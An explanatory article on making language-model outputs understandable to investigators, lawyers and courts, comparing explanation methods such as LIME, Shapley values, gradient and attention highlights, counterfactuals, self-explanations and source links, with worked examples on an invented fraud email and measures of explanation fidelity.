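# Explaining Language Models to Non-Technical Users in Security and Forensic Investigations: Fidelity, Usefulness and Accuracy

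## What does it mean to explain a model's output to an investigator?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Investigators use language models to get through more text than people have time to read. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that sort emails, chat logs and financial records, pick out possible leads, and connect names and phone numbers to payments and locations. It also lists interpretability, meaning how far a person can understand why a model produced a result, among the field's open problems, because findings have to be credible in court.

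An explanation is anything a system shows a user to account for a particular output. It may be a set of highlighted words, a written reason or a cited document. Its reader is often a non-technical user, such as an investigator, manager, lawyer or juror, who acts on the output without training in machine learning.

### Why the model's parameters do not show the reason

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next word. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters, and a large model has billions of them. To summarise a witness statement or answer a question about it, the model takes in the statement and the request, then produces a reply word by word, with each word depending on the text before it. Classifying a message works in much the same way. Software can compare the probabilities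 of two possible replies, "fraud" and "legitimate", or developers can train a final layer on labelled examples to give a single score.

Training sets a model's parameters by adjusting them a little at a time until the predictions improve, so no line of the program contains a rule such as "a changed account number is suspicious". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Looking inside the trained model is of limited help, because a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the network, can respond to several unrelated concepts. A list of active neurons therefore doesn't explain why the model produced an output.

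Even developers have no complete account of how their language models work. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on a long-term plan to fully understand its models, but in December 2026 Lindsey (2026) announced a substantial shift towards research with nearer-term uses in safety in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey adds that one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down the steps, which makes the written steps a less complete record of how it solved them. Every explanation of a language model is therefore a simplification and possibly imprecise, as Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

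### One email and four decisions

Take an invented case. A company's accounts department receives this email:

> Please pay the deposit into our new account before noon. Do not call, I am in meetings.

A model gives the email a 0.92 probability of fraud, and an investigator must decide whether to freeze a payment. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 messages with this score are fraudulent. The rest come from people who have in fact changed banks and are in meetings. The company may lose a contract if the investigator freezes a genuine payment, or lose the money permanently if a fraudulent one goes through. The investigator can't tell from the score which kind of message this is or what to check first.

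Other people may have to act on the same output. The first is an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and decides which alerts are real. The analyst sees the email as one alert in a queue and either closes it or escalates it. An analyst can know a lot about attacks without knowing how the model arrives at a score.

A detective may see the email later, perhaps as one of forty messages that appear to involve the same bank account, and has to decide whether to pursue the lead. An explanation helps at this point if it names something the detective can check, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file or asking the bank who opened the account.

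The manager probably never reads the email. The manager gets a summary or a count of similar cases and uses it to decide whether to commit staff or money. That decision depends more on how the system behaves over hundreds of messages than on the wording of any one message.

Finally, a court weighs the finding, and one side has every reason to attack it. The survey *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) summarises work by Solanke on the questions that a forensic AI system should be able to answer for legal purposes, including why one fact was decisive, why the system ignored another, and why it reached no alternative conclusion. These questions are hard to answer for a program with billions of parameters, and the use of AI in legal settings is already causing problems. Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, reports that by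 late October 2026 police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including the preparation of court statements, because of concerns about accuracy and provenance.

### Four properties of an explanation

People who call an explanation "good" may mean that it is faithful, plausible, useful or correct, and research papers have often confused these properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called this confusion dangerous and asked researchers to state which property they were evaluating. Sun's more recent account separates fidelity, plausibility and usefulness. Correctness also needs to be kept separate, and Camburu, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against mistaking a faithful explanation for a sound argument about the task itself.

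| Property | Meaning | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (many papers call it faithfulness) | How accurately the explanation reflects what the model's output depended on | Test the model, for instance by changing the input and running it again |
| Correctness | Whether the explanation's claims about the case are true | Check the facts of the case |
| Plausibility | How convincing the explanation seems to a person | Ask the people who will read it |
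| Usefulness | Whether people decide better with the explanation than without it | Compare decisions with and without it |

Reading an explanation carefully cannot establish its fidelity because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. They also call perfect fidelity a "unicorn", because an explanation that simplifies must lose something, and they prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given purpose.

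Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which technical vocabulary may convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Herrewijnen works at the Dutch police's AI laboratory. A fraud specialist and a new recruit could differ in the same way over an explanation of the 0.92 email.

### How the properties come apart

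Suppose first that the email is genuine. The supplier changed banks last month, and the score of 0.92 is a mistake. The system highlights "Do not call", and tests confirm that the score depended mainly on those words. The explanation then has high fidelity, even though the output is wrong and the explanation encourages a false suspicion that the sender is dodging a check. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should explain incorrect predictions as well as it explains correct ones, and an investigator arguably needs the explanations of mistakes more.

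Experiments also show that accuracy and fidelity are separate. The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) tests reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by inserting reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model that relied on its written reasoning would follow the insertion and answer incorrectly, an outcome labeled "faithfully wrong". *RFEval* found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and fidelity after adjusting for differences between models and tasks (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). A good accuracy record is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

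An explanation can also be faithful but have no other merit. A printout of several thousand neuron activations might track the model's computation very closely and still be useless to an investigator with a noon deadline. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point about faithful explanations that are too technical to act on.

Correctness is the easiest property to achieve without the others. "This email is 17 words long" is true, but it persuades nobody and helps with no decision. A true statement that sounds relevant is more troublesome. Suppose the system explains the email's score of 0.92 with the sentence "The sender sets a deadline of noon", but the model gives the same score when someone deletes the deadline. The sentence is true of the email, but the deadline did not affect the score.

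Cited documents raise the same problem, which matters for any model that summarises a case file with references. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that retrieve documents, answer from them and cite them. A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from its training and then attach a document that happens to agree. A reader who opens the document will find the claim confirmed, but Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement.

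Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how weakly a model's citations can be tied to its answers. They gave a model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the original article in place and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for between 9% and 15% of the statements they tested. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for 3%.

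Wallat and colleagues had reported unfaithful citation rates of up to 57% with a much larger model, but they counted only the reruns in which the planted words reappeared in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan dropped that filter after finding that the words appeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing had been planted. Neither study gives the share of unfaithful citations in an ordinary case summary, because the planted text was meant to attract citations. The experiments do establish that a model can choose a citation by its surface wording and fail to cite the real source.

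An explanation that is only plausible should worry an investigator most. For example, it might read, "The sender's domain was registered three days ago, a common sign of fraud." The model received only the text of the message, so the domain cannot have affected the score. The domain is also nine years old. But the sentence sounds like something an experienced colleague might say, and an investigator in a hurry might freeze the payment because of it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and takes that reason to be the model's.

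Jacovi and Goldberg constructed an example of an explanation that is useful without being convincing, true of the case or faithful to the model. Their fictional system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Applied to the email, it would highlight "deposit" and "meetings" if the message were fraudulent, and a comma and a full stop if it were genuine. An investigator who saw the highlighted comma would grow suspicious of the score and make a phone call, and so would make a better decision. No one could build this exact system, since it would require knowing in advance which outputs were wrong. A milder version could arise by accident wherever explanations look better when the model is right.

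Herrewijnen and colleagues are stricter, arguing that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible. Users of the fictional system make better decisions on average as long as good-looking highlights tend to accompany correct outputs, but they cannot tell when this stops being true, for example because fraudsters have changed their wording. An explanation that improves average decisions in a trial may therefore still be unreliable in the next case.

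How much an explanation's fidelity matters depends on the decision. An investigator deciding whether to freeze funds can use a true statement such as "this is not the supplier's usual account", even if it played no part in the model's output, because it gives them something to check immediately. A court that asks why the system singled out one person's message needs the actual reason, and a true statement that played no part in the output would mislead it.

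### Explaining one output or the whole system

An investigator may ask why one email scored 0.92 or what makes the system give high scores in general, and the answers can differ. A model may usually give great weight to new account details but have given this email its score because of the phrase "Do not call".

*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes different uses for the two kinds of explanation. Experts use summaries of the whole model to check that its general behaviour makes sense, and investigators use plots of single cases to reason about the case in front of them. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) sets a stricter standard for forensic and compliance work, where users want the true reason for a decision and the explanation has to cover the whole model. Solanke's legal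 questions, however, all concern a single conclusion. A court plausibly needs both the reason for a finding and grounds for relying on the system that produced it. The manager mostly needs grounds for relying on the system, while an analyst with a full queue only has time for the reason behind the finding.

No one knows whether current methods can meet the legal need. According to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for the forensic examination of AI systems, researchers have yet to evaluate explanation methods for their forensic value. Even a completely faithful explanation of the 0.92 cannot show how often the system wrongly flags suppliers who have changed banks. The investigator can learn that only from a count over past cases with known outcomes.

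## What kinds of explanation are there, and how are they made?

The explanations a system can offer depend on how much of the model its developers can access. Many commercial models are available only through an API, a connection that accepts text and returns text, sometimes with probabilities. This rules out every method that reads the model's internals (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*). Developers who run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can also inspect its internal calculations. A police force that uses a model through an API therefore has fewer kinds of explanation to choose from than one that runs its own.

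### Deleting words and running the model again

The most direct way to learn what the email's score of 0.92 depended on is to change the email and see how the score changes. For example, developers could delete "new account" and "Do not call", first separately and then together, leaving everything else in place.

| Phrases left in the email | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.35 |
| "new account" only | 0.65 |
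| "Do not call" only | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.92 |

From these scores they can calculate an attribution for each part of the input, a number that measures how much that part contributed to the output. The method that needs the least computation is leave-one-out. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) defines it as the fall in the output when one part is missing. The attribution is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 for "New account" and 0.92 − 0.65 = 0.27 for "Do not call".

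Those two numbers add up to 0.64, but deleting both phrases lowers the score by only 0.57. Together, the phrases raise the score by 0.07 more than the sum of their separate effects, and leave-one-out counts that extra 0.07 twice, once for each phrase. LIME and Shapley values handle this interaction differently.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole but behave simply for texts very similar to the one in question. LIME makes many copies of the email with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the scores by adding up a weight for each word still present, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fitting. In symbols, it chooses the formula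 $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's score for an altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original email $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ rules out formulas that use more than a chosen number of words.

In a small example using the four versions of the email, the full email counts 1, a version missing one phrase counts ½ and the version missing both counts ¼. The best-fitting weights are then 0.347 for "new account" and 0.247 for "Do not call". A different rule for closeness to the full email would give different weights. With these weights, the formula predicts 0.912 for the full email, slightly below the model's 0.92. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) list as one of LIME's limitations that its word weights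 need not add up to the model's actual output.

The user sees a short bar chart of words, often with the same words coloured in the text. LIME needs only the model's scores, but many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain one prediction of a small text classifier, which took under three seconds on a laptop. With a language model, using that many copies to explain the result for a single email would take 5,000 calls to the model.

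LIME can show that a model gets correct answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. *Towards a unified XAI-based framework for digital forensic investigations* (Khalid, Iqbal and Fung, 2024) describes a forensic case from earlier work by Hall and colleagues, in which LIME showed that a classifier was identifying the target images by features other than the code embedded in them.

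The result is often less informative for a single flagged message. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) prints LIME's top words for an email that begins "Immediate action required!" and scores 0.98. "Your", "you" and "account" count towards phishing, while "to", "deletion" and "reset" count against it. Knowing that "to" counts against phishing doesn't help an investigator much. The framework passes the list to a language model, which writes a plain-language version.

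Deleting words also produces text that nobody would write. The model doesn't normally receive text like "Please pay the into our before noon", so its score may reflect the broken grammar. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead uses a language model to write fluent altered versions, and reports more stable explanations than with random deletion. The choice of replacement wording then matters, because "our usual account" is more reassuring than "our account".

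### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built an explanation method called SHAP on it, with parts of the input as the players. The contribution of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

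where $F$ is the set of all the parts, $S$ is any group of parts that excludes $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's score when only the parts in $S$ are present. The bracket is the rise in the score when part $i$ joins the group. The fraction makes the result an average over every order in which the parts could be put back.

Two phrases can be put back in two orders. "New account" raises the score from 0.35 to 0.65 if it goes back first, a gain of 0.30, and from 0.55 to 0.92 if it goes back second, a gain of 0.37. Its average gain is 0.335. "Do not call" adds 0.20 if it goes back first and 0.27 if it goes back second, an average of 0.235. The two averages add up to 0.57, the full rise from 0.35 to 0.92.

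Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from parts of the input, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions account for the whole output, an absent part contributes zero, and a part's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights.

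The arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the phrases that were removed. Nobody removed "before noon", so its effect is included in the 0.35 and it gets no credit. The investigator also can't tell from 0.335 and 0.235 that the other two phrases reinforce each other, because the method splits the extra 0.07 evenly between them.

Like LIME, the method needs only outputs, but an exact calculation for $n$ parts takes $2^n$ runs, one for each combination of parts. If each of the email's 17 words is a part, that is 131,072 runs. Developers can reduce the number by using larger parts. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this for company risk disclosures that average 13.5 pages, dividing them by heading, and five headings need only 32 runs. Developers can also test a sample of the combinations. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured the effects of 100 adjectives by testing 200 of the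 $2^{100}$ possible combinations for each question, which still took 57,000 calls per model for 285 questions.

Rezaee and colleagues train a small separate network on a model's past prompts and replies to estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the reply. This avoids most of the calls to the model, but the estimate is based on patterns in earlier replies, not on a new experiment on the case at hand.

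Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Naudot and colleagues prove that Shapley values are then no longer guaranteed to add up. Storing and reusing the first answer for each combination restores this guarantee, but they warn that it may make the model look more consistent than it is.

A summary or free-text answer has no single number, such as a fraud score, to divide among the parts of the prompt. Naudot and colleagues instead remove parts of the prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. This comparison covers the wording and general meaning of the whole answer, so it could miss a change to a single important date. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, cautions that attribution methods were mainly built for simple classification and struggle with long prompts and the huge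 range of possible replies.

### Gradient and attention highlights

A developer who has the model's parameters can produce highlights without deleting anything. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed very slightly. The simplest method multiplies the gradient by the numbers, and *ABLE* (2026) uses it because it takes only one pass forward through the model and one back.

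Tiny changes can be misleading. If several phrases have already pushed the score close to its maximum, a slight change to any of them barely moves it. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), instead adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline $x'$, meant to contain no information, to the real input $x$:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

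As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the actual text. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps along the path bring the total within 5% of the exact value. Choosing the baseline is harder. A black image is a common baseline for pictures, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that ordinary language models never learn to treat any input as "no information here". Explanations that use different reasonable baselines could therefore highlight different words in the same email.

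Some explanations show the user coloured text. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a two-colour scale to mark words that push a patient's rating towards "high" or "low" risk. It shows separate maps for three of the model's layers as an illustration for researchers, but a doctor or detective would have no basis for choosing among them.

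Attention highlights show the model's attention weights, which control how much information each word's representation takes from the other words in each layer. The model already calculates these weights, so displaying them takes little extra computation, but a large weight can be mistaken for a reason. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often disagreed with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled *Attention is not not Explanation* objected that these alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The reply weakens the case against using attention as an explanation, but it doesn't establish that a highlighted word caused the output.

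A comparison by Rezaee and colleagues suggests that the choice of method matters in practice. Language models wrote short biographies from lists of facts, and several methods ranked the facts by their influence on a sentence. The fact that ranked first on a measure combining attention across layers had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores only 12% of the time. Software that uses a different method to highlight text could therefore send an investigator to a different passage. Agreement between methods would not prove fidelity, which has to be tested separately.

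### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, give the example of a man who would have received a loan if he had earned 10,000 more a year. To find one, software searches for the input $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x'),y_{\text{target}}\bigr)+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

The first term is small when the model $M$ gives the desired result, and the second is small when the new input stays close to the original $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Later versions of the method also favour new inputs with few changes and offer several alternatives.

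Conti and colleagues tested their method on tables of medical measurements, where a program can raise or lower a number. Changing an email requires writing new sentences. A language model can propose rewrites, and software can then run the fraud model on each and, among those that change the result, keep the one closest to the original email. The search requires only the fraud model's outputs, with one run per rewrite.

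If the system flags every email that scores 0.6 or more, the user might read, "Without the words 'new account', the system would not have flagged this email." The four scores support that sentence, since deleting those words lowers the score to 0.55. Deleting "Do not call" lowers it only to 0.65, which is still above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, the counterfactual would have to remove both phrases, since neither deletion alone would be enough.

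The applicant can treat a counterfactual as advice. An investigator can't change the evidence, but can use a counterfactual to judge how much the output depends on one phrase, and so what to check before freezing a payment. Like any explanation of one output, a counterfactual applies only to that case, as Conti and colleagues stress.

### Self-explanations and chains of thought

The easiest explanation to obtain is a self-explanation, in which the language model writes out reasons for its output, such as "The message asks for payment to a new account and discourages the recipient from calling". This works through any API, needs at most one extra reply, and gives a non-technical user ordinary sentences to read. But Rezaee and colleagues object that the reasons come from the same process the user wants to check, and that nothing guarantees their fidelity.

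A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Unlike reasons written afterwards, it can influence the answer, though the model may write a step and then not use it. Testing either kind of explanation requires experiments on the model.

An explanation also describes one particular model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) compared several models on the same email. Words such as "bank", "card" and "security" had the most influence on two of them, while a third depended more on "participate", "subscribe" and "update". An agency that replaces its model can't assume the old explanations describe the new one.

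### Links to the source

When a model summarises a phone's contents, the most practical explanation may be a link to the record behind each claim. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) builds such links for names, messages and other items that a model extracts from a phone's databases. Software labels every database row with a code made from the device, file path, database, table and row number. Each extracted item keeps the code of its row, so 788492af_messages_42 leads back to row 42 of a specific messages table. Creating the codes requires no access to the model and very little computing.

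Their worked example shows why the link is useful. The source row contains the address heisenbergercarro@gmail.com, but the cleaned-up version is heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, with a confidence score of 10 out of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, but an investigator who received only the second address would look for the wrong account. In the full test, the model extracted 42 items, of which 40 were correct. Khatiwala and colleagues calculated that it had found 100% of the relevant evidence by assuming that it had missed nothing. If the model did leave out a message, the link would not help an investigator find it.

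### DF-GRAPH

*DF-graph* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about chats, texts and emails and returns a chain of evidence with each answer. The system first stores each message with its sender, recipient and time, and links the messages in a network called a graph. Some links record the order of messages, replies and continuations by the same speaker. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o adds the others by reading messages in pairs and proposing that one causes, supports, mentions or contradicts the other. In one example, a "contradicts" link connects a man's denial that he killed an old woman to the reply, "But you knelt before me and confessed everything."

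An investigator then types a question, such as why one person tried to share sales information with another. The software finds the messages closest to the question in meaning and adds their immediate neighbours in the graph. GPT-4o receives these messages in chronological order, with instructions to use only them and cite message numbers. A separate module then finds the shortest path that supports the answer within the retrieved part of the graph. The investigator sees the answer and a reasoning trace in the form Message A → Evidence B → Statement C → Conclusion D. None of this requires access to GPT-4o's internals, but comparing messages in pairs takes many calls before anyone asks a question.

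The trace is a proposed argument from the evidence. It shows which messages the system presents as support and how the graph connects them, so an investigator can open each message, check who sent it and when, and challenge a link that looks wrong.

The trace does not show how GPT-4o arrived at the answer. The module reconstructs the shortest path through the graph, but GPT-4o could have relied on other messages or on only one message in the chain. Some of the links, such as "causes", are also GPT-4o's own judgements, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge can vary from run to run, so those links need explaining too. Someone would have to remove the cited messages and ask again to find out whether the answer depended on them.

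Lee and colleagues report a "faithfulness" score of 0.561, but it measures how strongly the retrieved messages support the answer, not fidelity. On 35 yes-or-no questions, DF-GRAPH matched the reference answer 57% of the time, compared with 41% for a system that retrieved text without a graph and 21% for GPT-4o alone. Random guessing would match about 50% of the time, so the conclusion still needs checking even when the trace is clear.

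Eight digital forensic professionals also drew conclusions from the systems' answers. They were 78% accurate with DF-GRAPH and 41% accurate with GPT-4o alone, and took 41 seconds per task with DF-GRAPH rather than 58. These results are encouraging for DF-GRAPH as a whole, but they don't show that the trace helped, because DF-GRAPH also gave better answers and nobody used it without the trace.

### Why a model's internal computations are hard to use

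Researchers can look deeper than gradients and attention by probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's internal numbers to learn what information they contain. Palikhe and colleagues note that a probe can detect grammatical structure in a layer without revealing why it is there or what part it plays in a decision. An investigator would need a specialist to choose the layer, name the pattern and argue that it affected the output in question, and could not independently check any of those steps. Ribeiro and colleagues expected laypeople to be more comfortable with a few weighted words as an explanation. Unless a model is simple enough to read directly, the investigator sees only what someone has selected and put into plain terms.

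### Matching the explanation to the question

| Kind of explanation | Question it can answer | Access needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Roughly which words raised or lowered this score? | Outputs | Often thousands of runs |
| Shapley values | How much of the change in score belongs to each part? | Outputs | $2^n$ runs for $n$ parts, or fewer with sampling |
| Gradient highlights | Which words is the score sensitive to? | Parameters | From one pass forward and back to a few hundred |
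| Attention highlights | Which words did a layer take information from? | Internal weights | Almost nothing extra |
| Counterfactual | What change would have altered the result? | Outputs | One run per attempt |
| Self-explanation | What reasons does the model write when someone asks for them? | Text only | One reply |
| Chain of thought | What steps did the model write before answering? | The written reasoning | A longer reply |
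| Source link | Where can I check this claim? | The original records | A lookup |
| DF-GRAPH's trace | Which messages could support this answer, and how do they connect? | The messages and text replies | Many calls to build the graph, then a short search |

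## How is the fidelity of highlighted evidence measured?

Highlighting "new account" and "Do not call" implies that the email's score of 0.92 came from those words. Researchers test this by changing the email and comparing the model's new score with the score they would expect if the highlighting were correct.

### Deleting the highlight, or keeping nothing else

The two most common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which date from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when the input omits the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how much it falls when the input contains only those words. Researchers still apply both measures to language models, as in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026).

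$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})\qquad\qquad\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for the full email, $R$ is the highlight, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the email without the highlighted words, and $x_R$ is the highlighted words alone. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose two products highlight the same email differently. Each marks five of the 17 words.

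| Highlight | Score after deleting it | Score with nothing else left | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account highlight: "new account", "Do not call" | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Deadline highlight: "pay the deposit", "before noon" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The account highlight scores better on comprehensiveness, and the deadline highlight scores better on sufficiency. Both results are correct. "Pay the deposit before noon" looks enough like fraud to score 0.90 by itself, but those words aren't necessary for a high score. Without them, the email still mentions a new account and includes the request not to call, so it scores 0.80.

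Testers compare highlights of equal length, because a highlight that covered the whole email would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 but help nobody. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* repeats both tests with the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text.

### Testing the numbers behind the colours

Many highlights start as attributions, and comprehensiveness ignores their size once the words have made the cut. Infidelity tests the numbers themselves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019:

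$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$I$ describes one change to the input, such as deleting a phrase. $\phi^{\top}I$ is the sum of the attributions of the removed parts, which is the fall in score that the explanation predicts. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

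The four scores from the earlier example are enough to calculate it. The score falls by 0.37 and 0.27 for the separate deletions and by 0.57 for the joint one.

| Attributions for the two phrases | Infidelity, one phrase deleted at a time | Infidelity, with the joint deletion included |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (0.37 and 0.27) | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Shapley values (0.335 and 0.235) | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |
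| LIME (0.347 and 0.247) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Leave-one-out scores perfectly if the tester deletes one phrase at a time, because it calculates its attributions the same way. It scores worst of the three methods once the tester also deletes both phrases together. A simpler test checks whether the attributions add up to the total change in score, but it is circular in a similar way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to make attributions add up pass this test trivially.

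LIME also needs a test of how well its formula $g$ imitates the model. The usual score compares the formula's errors with the spread of the model's own scores:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the weighted average score, and the other symbols are the same as in LIME's own formula. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the formula imitates the model perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. For the four versions of the email, the formula predicts 0.912, 0.666, 0.566 and 0.319, and the model gives 0.92, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.35, so $R^2$ is 0.994.

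This excellent fit is very weak evidence of fidelity, because the formula has three adjustable numbers (two weights and a starting value) and only four scores to match. A fair test would score the formula on altered copies that were not used to fit it.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published measures from the same three components: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

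| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the highlight | The score falls a lot | A single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The highlight alone | The score stays high | A single comparison |
| Infidelity | Changes drawn by a stated rule | The fall matches the attributions | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of parts, all the same size, replaced by neutral values | Groups with larger total attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |

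They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. Their example compares three explanations of a four-input model's top score of 20. The explanation with a perfect infidelity of 0 comes last on sufficiency, where lower is better (19, against 13 and 14), and last on comprehensiveness, where higher is better (14, against 15 and 19). Adding an input never lowers this model's score, so strange model behaviour does not explain the reversal.

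Shanklin and colleagues argue that it is usually wrong to treat such a conflict as measurement error and look for a more accurate measure, because a highlight can be read in more than one way. A reader could take it to mean "the score depended on these words" or "these words are enough for this score". The deadline highlight is misleading on one reading and nearly perfect on the other. Until someone decides which claim the highlight is meant to support, there is no single correct answer against which to judge the measures.

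### The credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues examine a case from US lending, where a lender that turns down an application must state its principal reasons. Official guidance requires these reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for picking them. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, divides the difference in risk score among the applicant's problems using Shapley values, and names the problems with the largest shares.

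For example, an applicant might have four problems that raise their risk score. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Problem | Shapley share | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
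| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent inquiries, but correcting either the credit history or the credit use would help more than correcting either of these. If the credit-use figure is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. A notice listing late payments and heavy credit use would also score higher on comprehensiveness, since removing those two problems together lowers the risk by 7, while removing the two listed lowers it by 5.5.

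Correcting one problem at a time can also mislead. If an application has two problems and either one is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both appear harmless. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose no replacement rule. They argue that the bank would have to justify splitting joint effects, given that the notice is partly meant to help people find errors and improve their applications.

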